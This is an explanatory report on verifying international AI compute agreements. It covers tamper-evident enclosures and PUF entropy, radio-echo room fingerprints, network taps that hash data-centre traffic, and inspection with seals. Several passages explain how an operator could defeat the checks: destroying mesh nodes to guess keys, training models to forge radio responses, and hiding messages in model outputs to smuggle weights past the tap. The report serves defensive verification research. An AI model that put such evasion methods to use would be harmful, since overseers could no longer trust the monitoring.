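Across the 115 covers, the nodes' values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 29.58 femtofarads. A single reading of one node has noise of about 1.7 femtofarads. Immler and colleagues make each interval 6.58 times as wide as the noise, so that a value starting at the centre leaves its interval in only about one reading in a thousand. Single readings would need intervals of 11.3 femtofarads. Averaging ten readings cuts the noise to about 0.5 femtofarads and the interval to 3.4. The entropy of each node is then

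H ≈ log₂(4.13 × 29.58 / 3.4) ≈ 5.2 bits

where 4.13 is a constant that comes from the shape of the bell curve. For 128 nodes this makes about 665 bits. One pass over the cover takes 38.4 milliseconds, so ten passes take 384. Twenty passes would take twice as long and reduce the noise by only another quarter.

The figure of 665 bits applies only under ideal conditions. Once the intervals are wide enough to allow for changes in temperature, the entropy falls to about 4.2 bits per node, or 535 in total. That is an average, and someone guessing the key would try the most common symbols first. Min-entropy, a stricter measure that accounts for this, is 3.46 bits per node, or about 443 in total. Neighbouring nodes also resemble each other slightly. The researchers estimated that, with the range divided into 32 intervals, someone who knew all the nodes around a missing one would still lack about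 3.1 bits of information about it.

Any of these totals would be more than enough for a 128-bit key if the attacker knew nothing about the cover, but they are much less reassuring against one who destroys a small part of the fingerprint and reads the rest.

### How many nodes would be enough

A hole 0.3 millimetres across cuts at least one transmitter and one receiver in the 2019 cover. The broken transmitter spoils the 16 nodes of its pair and the broken receiver spoils 8, with one node in common, so the attacker loses 23 of the 128 nodes, or 18%. Maringer and Hiller consider an attacker who then taps the wire that carries the digitised readings to the part of the circuit that makes the key. This attacker has the other 105 values and knows from the layout which ones are missing. The error-correcting code, which is meant to repair a damaged fingerprint, could then repair it for the attacker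 too.

They analyse this as a wiretap channel, a problem that Aaron Wyner formulated in 1975. A sender wants a message to reach a receiver reliably, while an eavesdropper with a poorer copy learns nothing. Here the receiver is the device reading its intact cover, and the eavesdropper is the attacker reading the damaged one. For a very large number of nodes, the best achievable key length per node is

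R = I × p

where I is the number of bits per node that the device can recover reliably and p is the fraction of nodes that the attacker destroys. All the security comes from the destroyed nodes. If somebody found a way to read the mesh without damaging it, p would be zero and no code could help.

With eight intervals, which give at most 3 bits per node, and 18% of the nodes destroyed, R is 0.536, so a 128-bit key would need about 239 nodes. For a cover of realistic size, Maringer and Hiller add a penalty for chance variation, which raises the minimum to 459 nodes if the device may fail once in a million starts. They also show that about 1,400 nodes are enough with four intervals, or 2 bits per node, even against a stronger attacker who destroys 36% of the nodes but measures the rest perfectly.

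The 459 is a minimum that may not be attainable, while the 1,400 is a number known to work that may be larger than necessary. They also belong to different quantisations. With 3 bits, the number known to be sufficient is 1,508, and with 2 bits the minimum is 606. All of them leave out a small mathematical correction. The required numbers grow quickly if the attacker does less damage:

| Nodes destroyed | Security level | Minimum with 3 bits per node | Sufficient with 2 bits per node |
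|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 128 bits | 459 | 1,399 |
| 18% | 256 bits | 760 | 2,828 |
| 10% | 128 bits | 850 | 2,664 |
| 10% | 256 bits | 1,398 | 5,386 |

For a hole of known size, the true minimum is probably closer to 239 nodes than the rise to 459 suggests. The model gives each node an 18% chance of being lost, so an attacker who gets lucky destroys fewer than expected. Maringer and Hiller acknowledge that a real hole destroys a fixed number of nodes, but regard the approximation as rather accurate. With only eight intervals, noise causes few errors, and nearly all the extra nodes guard against this kind of luck.

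The 2019 cover has 128 nodes, so it falls short either way. At 3 bits per node, the attacker must guess 23 × 3 = 69 bits, which gives about 6 × 10²⁰ possibilities. The helper data and the encrypted keys are stored on the device, so the attacker can copy them and test guesses elsewhere. A data centre operator is unusually well equipped to do this, and a cluster that tested 10¹⁵ guesses a second would try them all in about a week.

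This conclusion contradicts an earlier one by Garb and colleagues, who designed a code for the same 128 nodes and reported 100 bits of security for a 306-bit secret. They estimated the attacker's uncertainty from the errors that remained after decoding. Maringer and Hiller object that the attacker is missing only 69 bits before decoding, and that by their own bound a 100-bit level would take at least 389 nodes. Their objection is convincing because decoding cannot create uncertainty.

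Maringer and Hiller use the noise of a single reading, whereas the real device averages ten, but averaging still leaves the cover short of 128 bits. With 3 bits per node it makes almost no difference, because the device already recovers nearly all 3. Averaging does allow finer intervals, but even at 5.2 bits per node the 23 lost nodes account for only about 120 bits. With the allowance for temperature that falls to 96, and by the stricter measure to 80, a figure that Immler and colleagues give themselves. These figures do not yet subtract any information that the error-correcting code leaks.

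A better reply is that the attack may be impractical. Immler and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach and open the right chip through a 0.3-millimetre hole several millimetres deep, and a wider hole destroys more nodes unless the attacker repairs the mesh. They also intend the cover to be one of several layers of defence. This position is reasonable for a commercial security module, but less so for a tray held by a state that can practise on spare trays.

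Covering a whole tray is harder because a tray tiled with 2019 covers would have many more nodes, but a single hole would still destroy only 23 of them. Running the electrodes across the whole enclosure would be better. With 54 transmitters and 54 receivers, the enclosure would have 1,458 nodes, and a hole that cut one of each would spoil 80, or up to 240 bits at 3 bits per node. Although that looks sufficient by simple counting, it is only 5.5% of the nodes, so the result that 1,400 are enough, which assumes 18%, does not apply. Finer tracks would help more, because the same hole would then cut several electrodes. Maringer and Hiller think the necessary reduction in size is feasible. Some manufacturers already offer tracks of 25 micrometres, a quarter of the width in the 2019 cover, although Immler and colleagues warn that fine tracks over a large area bring more defects and higher costs.

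### Optical fingerprints

A 2015 design uses light instead of capacitance. Light-emitting diodes shine through a polymer layer on top of the circuit board, and the device analyses the resulting pattern. The layer leaves the edges and underside of the board unprotected. Immler and colleagues add that vibration could shift the layer relative to the sensor, and that a reading takes 620 to 930 milliseconds.

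A simpler variant mixes glitter or other visible particles into the resin that seals a device. The particles set in random positions, and an inspector compares a photograph of them with one taken at the factory. Immler and colleagues expect the particles in their own resin to help reveal tampering, because anyone who replaced the resin would leave a visibly different mix. The method suits in-person inspection, because a remote verifier would have to trust that the operator's photograph was recent and showed the right tray, unless a camera inside the enclosure took and signed it.

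### The case for AI hardware, and its limits

Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure PUF as a mixture of tamper-evident and tamper-responsive design, since the device loses its key if someone breaks in. In a FlexHEG device, the auditable processor inside the enclosure would check that the accelerator's work followed agreed rules and sign a certificate of compliance, without disclosing the model. The enclosure is meant to stop an intruder from rewiring that processor or stealing its key, either of which would make the certificate unreliable.

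They concede several weaknesses, including that deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. They would therefore pair the PUF with active sensing that responds within milliseconds. The 2019 cover already combines the two.

Losing the key also does not necessarily stop the accelerator from working. It would do so only if the key protected something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware. Even then, an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every device. This matters less for a remote check because each tray has its own signing key. Leaked firmware might get a breached tray working again, but it would not let the tray pass the check.

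The most serious weakness is that the secret passes through wires and registers whenever the device derives it, and an attacker might read it there with fine probes or a laser. Maringer and Hiller analyse the same kind of exposure. A PUF with enough entropy to supply many different keys would expose each secret less often, but a device that stores encrypted data needs the same key at every start. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest placing the wires where nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF.

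The enclosure must also let heat out, and a Blackwell B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the boundary could run between the chip and its cooling plate, where it must be very thin and conduct heat very well, or surround both, so that the heat has to pass through it. Coolant pipes could cross the wall, or a sealed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary. Immler's group had an easier task, with a heatsink under the cover and a measurement circuit that uses 0.6 watts. Nobody has yet shown that a capacitive mesh can surround a liquid-cooled tray.

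Repairs are equally awkward. Immler and colleagues did not design their unit to be serviced, even by its owner, because opening it ruins the cover. For trays whose parts fail regularly, Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare accelerators, so that the tray still works after a few failures. Using spares is simpler in Nvidia's NVL72, where the accelerators communicate through central switches, than in Google's grid of chips, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

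Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. They propose a correspondingly cautious plan to develop a tamper-evident enclosure that data centres could use within one to three years, with as little unproven technology as possible. The options they list for study are seals, locks and cameras.

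## The view that the verifier should probe the physical space by radio

A capacitive mesh has to cover every surface that somebody might drill through, which gets harder as the enclosure gets larger. Radio waves spread through a closed space by themselves. With two antennas inside a server case or a whole room, a verifier can record how the waves bounce off everything there. The verifier can later ask for the same measurement, and the echoes will differ if something has moved.

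Researchers have built a room-sized version and a version for server cases. In the room-sized version, the remote verifier compares the measurements and doesn't need to trust the electronics at the operator's site. In the server version, a circuit inside the case compares them, so the verifier has to trust that nobody has tampered with that circuit.

### How echoes make a fingerprint

One antenna sends out a signal and another receives it. Because the signal reflects off walls and objects on the way, the receiver gets many copies, each delayed by the length of its path. Copies that arrive in step reinforce each other, and copies that arrive out of step cancel. At frequency f the total is

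H(f) = Σ aᵢ · e^(−j2πfτᵢ)

where aᵢ is the strength of the copy that took path i, τᵢ is its delay, and the exponential converts the delay into a position in the wave's cycle. The same delay is a different number of cycles at each frequency, so the received strength rises and falls irregularly across the band. This jagged curve is the fingerprint.

At 6 gigahertz the wavelength is 5 centimetres. Pushing a metal object back by 1 millimetre adds up to 2 millimetres to the path of a wave that bounces off it, which shifts that wave by up to about 14° of its cycle. Waves bounce many times inside metal walls, so one small movement affects many paths at once. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can practically calculate the curve from the contents of the case, or the contents from the curve. An intruder therefore can't work out how to rearrange other parts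 to hide a change.

### A container with twenty mirrors

In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (2023), Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues sought a way for one state to check, without cameras or regular visits, that another had not removed nuclear warheads from storage. They used a steel container in place of a bunker. It was 6 metres long and a little over 2 metres wide and high, and it held empty 55-gallon steel drums.

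As with the capacitive cover, a fixed fingerprint would let the operator send an old recording. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Monitoring nuclear weapons stockpiles with radio waves*, Tobisch compares this to sticking a photo in front of a surveillance camera. The researchers therefore installed 20 small aluminium mirrors, each on its own motor and in a different orientation. The mirrors surround a metal cube with an antenna on each of two opposite sides, so no signal can travel straight between the antennas.

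Each of the 20 mirrors can stop at 200 positions, which gives 200²⁰, or about 10⁴⁶, combinations. The challenge is one of these combinations, and the response is the received signal strength at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz. Setting the mirrors and measuring the response takes about 0.4 seconds.

The verifier visits once, to install the equipment and seal the room. Before leaving, the verifier measures the responses to a large number of random mirror settings and keeps the list secret. From then on, the verifier sends settings from the list, and the operator has to return each response within a short agreed time. The verifier compares the stored response a with the new response b by calculating

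d(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

and accepts the reply if this distance is small. After that the verifier deletes the setting and never uses it again. The verifier can also mix in random settings that are not on the list. Nobody can check the replies to those, but the operator can't tell which questions count.

Over four weeks, repeated measurements of the same setting stayed much closer together than measurements of different settings. The researchers then moved one drum in steps of a quarter of a millimetre, measuring 100 settings at each step. After about 1 millimetre, the average response had shifted more than three standard deviations beyond the normal variation of an undisturbed container. At about 7.5 millimetres, the change was as large as if they had removed the drum.

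These results are good evidence that the method can detect a missing warhead. They are weaker evidence that it would work for an AI device, because the container stood indoors, nothing in it was running, and the researchers moved a large steel drum rather than inserting a thin probe.

The verifier also has to ask its questions often. Tobisch and colleagues suggest intervals of perhaps a minute, so that the operator has no time to alter the room and restore it in between. Unlike a broken mesh, which stays broken, the echoes return to normal if everything goes back to exactly where it was. One genuine question a minute for a year would require 525,600 stored responses, which the verifier could record in about two and a half days. With a question every minute, the limit of three standard deviations would be too strict for judging single replies. If normal variation follows a bell curve, an untouched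 room would exceed the limit about twice a day, so the verifier would have to judge several replies together.

### Ways to fake the answers

An operator who wants to empty the room and still pass the check could try to record in advance the radio response to every arrangement of the mirrors. Tobisch and colleagues found that turning one mirror by 44° changes the response detectably, so each mirror has at least eight distinguishable positions and the 20 mirrors together have more than 10¹⁸ arrangements. Measuring every arrangement would take about 15 billion years at 0.4 seconds each.

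Building a second room with the same echoes would mean copying everything in the first to within about a millimetre. The verifier can make this harder by bringing irregularly shaped objects, such as balls of crumpled aluminium foil or panels of metal foam, and can even finish making them just before sealing the room.

A computer simulation would need an accurate three-dimensional model of the room and its materials. The researchers estimate that it would have to solve for about a trillion unknowns within a few seconds, roughly a thousand times as many as the largest supercomputer simulations could handle at the time. Faster methods that trace the waves as rays work for streets and simple rooms, but don't transfer easily to a metal box full of reflections.

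The most serious threat is machine learning. The operator can run the equipment at any time, collect pairs of settings and responses, and train a model to predict the responses to other settings. Tobisch and colleagues tried this with several kinds of model and up to 1.28 million pairs. A neural network did best, but with 16 to 20 mirrors and a million pairs, its predictions were still too inaccurate to fool the verifier. But its error fell steadily as the data grew. Extending that trend, they estimate that the network would succeed after about 3 million pairs with 16 mirrors and 11 million with 20. Collecting 11 million pairs takes about eight weeks of continuous measurement.

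An operator who holds the equipment for a year could collect more than 70 million pairs, so 20 mirrors would not be enough. Tobisch and colleagues report that the data an attacker needs grows as a power of the number of mirrors, and their two estimates imply that about 28 mirrors would be enough for a year. This figure is rough because both estimates are extrapolations. They assume that better networks would reduce the data needed only by a constant factor, but a factor of ten would cut the eight weeks to less than one. They also considered simulation and learning separately, whereas an operator could use an approximate simulation to help train the network. The number of mirrors should therefore allow a wide margin.

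### Proving physical facts without a secret key

The protocol applies an idea from *Virtual Proofs of Reality* (Rührmair, 2014), which proposed a way to prove physical statements over a digital connection, for example that an object is at a certain temperature or no longer exists. *Virtual Proofs of Reality and their Physical Implementation* (Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado et al., 2015) developed the idea and tested it. The verifier prepares a "witness object", privately records how it responds to many challenges, and gives it to the prover, who may open and inspect it. The prover's site contains no secret key and no sensor that the verifier has to trust.

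One of their experiments used a PUF circuit to prove its own temperature. Engineers usually try to make a PUF insensitive to heat, but this one gave different responses at different temperatures. Between any two of the tested temperatures, from 27 to 75 °C, at least 3.1% of the response bits differed. When they repeated the measurement at one temperature, at most 1.4% of the bits were unstable. A verifier with a list of the expected responses at each temperature could therefore tell how warm the circuit was.

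Another experiment proved the distance between two blocks of silicone filled with glass beads. A laser shining through both blocks produced a speckled pattern that changed with the distance between them. To prove that a capsule had been destroyed, the researchers put one such block inside a gelatin capsule containing its own beads, then dissolved the capsule in water. The prover could show the combined pattern before the capsule dissolved and the inner block's pattern afterwards, but could not restore the capsule. In Tobisch and colleagues' container, the whole room acts as the witness object.

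Rührmair and colleagues avoid secret keys because keys attract attackers, who have many ways to extract them. A treaty partner has a further reason to avoid relying on electronics at the other side's site. According to nacicankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and failed. With the mirrors, the operator can take the equipment apart to look for hidden microphones, run it without the verifier's help, and read every reply before sending it.

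The verifier must still keep the list of responses secret. Rührmair and colleagues discuss a public version in which anyone could calculate the right response from published data, but only much more slowly than the real object produces it, so a late reply would reveal a forgery. They describe this only in theory, and it would be difficult to apply to a room chosen because nobody can simulate it.

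### Anti-tamper radio inside a server

Staat and colleagues applied the same physics to a server case, but their design relies on an anti-tamper radio inside the case, along with its antennas, to detect a breach. The radio would compare each measurement with a stored reference and signal the computer to delete its secrets if the difference was too large. It needs a battery, and the system has to treat any loss of power as a breach because somebody could have altered the radio while it was off. As with a mesh, a distant verifier would notice a breach only when the signed replies stopped.

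The measurement gives the signal strength at many frequencies. At each frequency k, Staat and colleagues compare the current strength H with the reference strength H₀ using a formula that simplifies to

dₖ = (H − H₀)² / (H² + H₀²)

The result is 0 if the two are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. If the strength at some frequency falls by half, dₖ is 0.2, whether the signal there was strong or weak. Without this scaling, the strongest frequencies would drown out changes in the others. The average over all L frequencies is

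D = (1/L) · Σ dₖ

and the radio raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold.

The researchers measured the untouched server under varying loads and set the alarm threshold just high enough that none of these readings triggered it. They then counted how many intrusions still exceeded the threshold. Setting the threshold this way rules out false alarms only for the readings they collected, so a warmer summer or a worn fan could still cause one.

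The test server was a Dell PowerEdge with a grid of holes in its lid, through which a robot lowered needles. The researchers first took 300 readings under random loads and discarded the 30% of frequencies that had fluctuated most. For the next ten days they alternated the processors between idle and full load, while the robot repeatedly lowered a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres. Laboratory radio equipment detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

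In an empty metal box without fans, the laboratory equipment detected needles as thin as 0.1 millimetres once they were 16 millimetres deep. Detection was harder in the running server, partly because its contents absorb the waves and partly because its fans and temperature changes alter the echoes.

The 117 positions were also favourable ones, because the researchers left out a part of the case that the antennas covered poorly. In all, a needle could enter the server at 170 positions. The researchers suggest more antennas for poorly covered areas. Intrusion is also hard to detect near the walls, because the waves are weak within about a quarter of a wavelength of the metal. An intruder from below might reach the underside of the main board without setting off an alarm.

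The holes themselves had a negligible effect on the echoes because, at 2.5 millimetres across, they are much smaller than the wavelengths, which range from about 3 to 14 centimetres. The radio therefore detects the needle while it is inside but would probably not detect the hole afterwards, so it has to measure continuously. Each reading took about a quarter of a second with the laboratory equipment and 0.7 seconds with the cheap chips. Staat and colleagues did not optimise for speed, but an enclosure with active sensing that responds within milliseconds would leave an intruder much less time.

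They also name attacks they did not test. A plastic needle is almost transparent to radio waves and could carry a wire thinner than 0.05 millimetres or a small metal tip. An intruder who knew the design could look for the blind regions first.

Anti-tamper radio has a practical advantage over a mesh, because a technician can open the case, repair the server, close it and record a new reference. This is also a danger for a remote verifier, because if the operator can record a new reference without permission, the radio will not detect anything the operator added beforehand. Ruhr University Bochum reports that PHYSEC, a company whose founder co-wrote the study, already uses the technology to protect components of critical infrastructure. In that setting, the owner and the people doing repairs normally have the same interests.

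| | Room with mirrors | Anti-tamper radio in a server |
|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | The distant verifier | A circuit inside the case |
| Trusted electronics on site | None | The radio, its monitor and a battery |
| What must stay secret | The verifier's list of responses | The keys inside the device |
| Smallest disturbance detected while the equipment was in its realistic setting | A drum moved by about 1 mm | A needle 1 mm thick, 40 mm deep |
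| Length of the test | Four weeks | Ten days |

### A surface that changes the echoes

The server test used a band from 2 to 9 gigahertz. Radio regulations make such a wide band difficult to use in a product, but a narrow one provides much less information about the case. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) tries to compensate for the lost information with a programmable surface, a panel of small elements that can electronically change how they reflect radio waves. The surface changes the echoes much as the rotating mirrors do, but without moving parts.

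Each setting of the surface sends the waves along different paths. A needle that barely changes the echoes under one setting may change them clearly under another, so a radio confined to a narrow band can gather more evidence by measuring under several settings. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues report from their experiments that the surface can improve the radio's sensitivity, robustness and security.

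Robustness matters because ordinary fans disturb the echoes. In the server that Staat and colleagues tested, the echoes changed abruptly when the power supply fans started, and again when the main cooling fans started. Discarding the least stable frequencies helped in that server, but a narrow-band radio has few frequencies to discard. Designers could instead use a programmable surface and look for settings that send less of the signal past the fans.

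The surface also helps against signal injection, in which an attacker transmits a false signal so that the receiver measures what it would if the case were untouched. Plain jamming would not help the attacker, since it sets off the alarm. A careful imitation is more dangerous. The attacker has to imitate only one response if the reference never changes, but a different one each time if the device keeps switching the surface between settings in an unpredictable order.

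In principle, a distant verifier could choose those settings, as with the mirrors, and the server would no longer need a trusted radio inside. But an electronic surface can change much faster than a motor can turn a mirror, which helps an operator who is collecting data to train a model. At one reading per millisecond, 11 million readings would take about three hours, compared with eight weeks using mirrors. The designers might have to slow the equipment down.

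### What a running AI server or data hall would require

An accelerator tray differs from the tested computers in ways that matter for radio. Liquid cooling may remove some of the fans, but pumps, moving coolant and hoses that expand with heat could also disturb the echoes. A tray may also be thinner than the 9-centimetre case that Staat and colleagues used. In a case half as high, frequencies below about 3.3 gigahertz might be of little use, because every point would be within 2.25 centimetres of the lid or the floor, which is less than a quarter of a wavelength at those frequencies.

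A convincing test would run a real tray at full power for months, with the radio equipment inside, and let an independent team attack it from every side with both plastic and metal probes. It would also have to include shipping from the factory. Staat and colleagues point out that cold, humidity, vibration and knocks in transit could change the radio echoes of an untouched device, and their ten-day test in a building included none of these.

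Tobisch and colleagues mention data centres as a possible use for the mirrors, but a data hall has much more movement in it than a container of drums. Fans would increase the normal variation between readings, so the verifier would have to accept larger differences. That would hide small changes to the hardware and make forgery easier, because a trained model's predictions could be less accurate and still pass. Researchers would need to repeat both the drum experiment and the machine-learning attack in a room full of working servers.

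Repairs are the other obstacle. Each time a technician replaces a part or moves a cable, the verifier's secret list may stop matching the room, and recording a new one requires a visit. In a large hall where hardware fails every day, the list would rarely stay valid for long. If each rack were sealed in its own metal cabinet, a repair would affect only one list, but every cabinet would need its own antennas, mirrors and initial visit.

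## The view that seals must be backed by inspectors and outside monitoring

A verifier who has to return after every repair could instead keep people at the site. Some researchers would base an agreement on guards, inspectors and monitoring equipment around the machines, and treat the machines' own reports as extra evidence. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) is the most detailed plan of this kind. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for limits on AI development. The draft assumes two rival states that each expect the other to cheat and spy. It allows PUFs, tamper-evident seals and signing keys, but never as the only defence.

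### Why the device's own evidence is not enough

Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to rule out tampering by a highly capable state without guarding the hardware. The verifier does not know everything such a state can do. The operator can also build copies of the equipment, practise attacks on them in secret, and use only those that work reliably.

Changes inside a chip are even harder to find. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering only its dopants, the impurities that determine how its transistors behave. This adds no circuitry and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

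Baker and colleagues add that hardware security features have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking compliance with rules on large training runs, also accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation. But it rates inspection as more promising, because most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. On this argument, tampering usually leaves evidence, but someone has to inspect the chip to find it.

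### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

Cankaya's plan is to draw a boundary around a group of accelerators and put network taps, which copy passing traffic, on the links that cross it. For accelerators that answer users' requests, a group could be as small as a few hundred. The plan doesn't rely on the accelerators themselves, because one that somebody has opened and altered still has to send its results across the boundary, where a tap records them. The verifier therefore needs to know that the taps are intact and that the data have no other way out, but not that every tray is intact.

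*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for such a tap on the links between a whole data centre and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of each batch of network packets and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the data for as long as the agreement requires. The verifier can't read prompts, answers or model weights from the hashes, but can detect if the operator later presents different data, because the hashes won't match.

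Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive splitter, made of fused glass fibres, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier. The operator computes the same hashes independently and can check whether the tap has sent anything besides them. Both sides can examine the splitter, which contains no electronics that could hide a malicious function.

The operator might also try to hide messages in the packets' headers, which contain arbitrary numbers that a hash of the contents would not cover. The device overwrites those numbers with random ones. Each side commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two bit by bit to produce the random numbers, so neither side controls the result. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the operator could otherwise send a message by varying the time between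 them.

### What the record can reveal later

Months later, the verifier can choose some of the hashes at random and demand the data behind them. In Cankaya's plan, the operator feeds the data into a small, isolated computing facility inside the data centre. The facility contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes, reruns the recorded AI work and compares the results. It then checks whether the work was allowed, such as whether the model was on an approved list. The facility releases a verdict only if all the sets agree.

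Rerunning a large model takes fast accelerators, which the verifier may not trust either. The verifier's own small computer can give such an accelerator the recorded inputs but not the recorded output. A compromised accelerator then can't fake a match, because it doesn't have the output it would need to copy.

The operator fails the check if it can't produce the data or if the data give the wrong hash. If the data match the hash but rerunning the work gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the work, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. The verifier can also re-examine old records with better software, so a cheat has to evade future methods of analysis as well as present ones.

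### Ways around the tap

The largest remaining gap in the Oxford design is in the model's answers. Tiny rounding differences can change which word a model produces, so a check that tolerates them leaves the operator some freedom to choose words that carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of one. For 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden capacity is

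200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every accelerator runs at full capacity and the operator controls all the answers. Exactly repeatable calculations would close most of the gap, and the AI company DeepSeek has released software that achieves this on a large production model. Faked hardware failures are a much smaller problem, at roughly a thousand bits a day.

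The tap also doesn't stop secret work inside the data centre. It is meant to stop the results from getting out, which works only if there is no hidden radio transmitter or signal on the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues assume somebody monitors the building for these and leave that problem to others. Their software simulation of the device runs at about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans packet headers at that higher speed, but nobody has yet built the whole device.

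### What guards and inspectors check

The physical checks therefore matter as much as the cryptography. Cankaya divides them by how often they have to happen:

| Watched all the time | Inspected in random samples | Never trusted, even after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters and leaves, and which devices they touch | Splitters and other parts without digital logic | Chips that the side relying on them did not make itself |
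| Radio and sound coming from the servers | The verifier's radio and sound sensors | Software that the side relying on it neither wrote nor can prove correct |
| The cables of the taps and sensors | Who made each tap and auditing computer | |
| The outer perimeter | Any tamper-evident seals | |

Guards and inspectors make sure the equipment is wired and installed correctly, but they do not have to examine the inside of a chip. Seals are one of the things they sample. The operator may insist that inspection teams include people of diverse backgrounds who watch each other, because a bribed inspector could steal secrets.

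These layers do not have to be perfect if the operator wants to keep any cheating secret. Such an operator has no reason to cheat when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

A single failure exposes the cheat, so the verifier can keep adding imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

The deterrent weakens if the operator can explain away a failed check. A wrong hash could result from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and to agree in advance on an investigation procedure that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The draft does not specify the procedure.

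### Counting chips and looking for tampering

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates how feasible each measure is and how long it would take to design and introduce. "High" means there are no known major technological obstacles. "Medium" means the measure needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably complete in a year.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
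|---|---|---|
| Checking the identity and number of chips | High | Less than 1 year |
| Inspecting chips for tampering | High | Less than 1 year |
| Security cameras inside data centres | High | Less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves | High | Less than 2 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof chips | Medium | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG devices | Medium | 2–5 years |

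The ratings assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the catalogue marks most of them as low-confidence. The rating for tampering inspections looks especially optimistic, because the tamper-evident chips these inspections depend on may alone take up to five years.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a possible inspection in which inspectors arrive at short notice and name a random sample of chips by their identifiers, and the operator has to produce those chips for examination. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests that an operator who doesn't want foreign inspectors in the building could instead remove sensitive parts, such as storage drives, and send the servers to a neutral site.

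If a fraction p of the chips has been altered and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, inspecting a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, however many chips there are in total. This assumes that inspectors never overlook an alteration, but O'Gara and colleagues caution that on-site inspections can only be so thorough. If inspectors missed half of the altered chips they examined, the chance would fall to 78%.

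Sampling is much less likely to detect tampering when only a few devices are altered. If an operator altered 20 chips out of 200,000, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 30,000. This matters mainly to a model's owner, for whom even one compromised chip is unacceptable.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Seals are not one of the layers but support them. Tamper-evident enclosures would protect the taps and sensors, and inspectors would routinely examine a random sample of them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until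 research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### How nuclear inspectors use seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has combined seals, cameras and visits for decades. Its inspectors verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021, according to Wagman's *Small device, big effect* (2022). A passive seal has no electronics. The traditional kind is a metal cap that closes a loop of wire around a container or door, and it also protects the agency's cameras.

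The metal seal works much like a PUF that people check by hand. Before using it, the agency scratches the inside and adds solder to make a pattern that is hard to copy, then photographs it. Months or years later, an inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare it with the photograph.

Another passive seal, COBRA, lets inspectors compare an image taken at installation with a new one. The IAEA uses about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, usually with metal seals for greater reliability. The agency's electronic optical seal can be read from a distance. It sends pulses of light through a loop of optical fibre at short intervals and records when each opening began and how long it lasted. It is also linked to video surveillance, so inspectors do not have to rely on the seal's record alone.

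The cameras take still pictures, which use less battery power than film and are easier to review. Software picks out movement, and inspectors judge whether it fits the operations the site has reported, as the IAEA explains. In a trial at the Mochovce nuclear power plant in Slovakia, cameras took pictures every five minutes, and the agency sent them to Vienna daily with data from electronic seals, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

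Reading seals remotely can replace some inspector visits. Inspectors visited a plutonium store in Sellafield, England, often enough to detect any diversion within a month, and they spent much of their time checking seals and reviewing camera images. *Use of Electronic Seals and Remote Data Transmission* (2014) reports that electronic seals sending their data off-site can significantly reduce the need for inspectors there.

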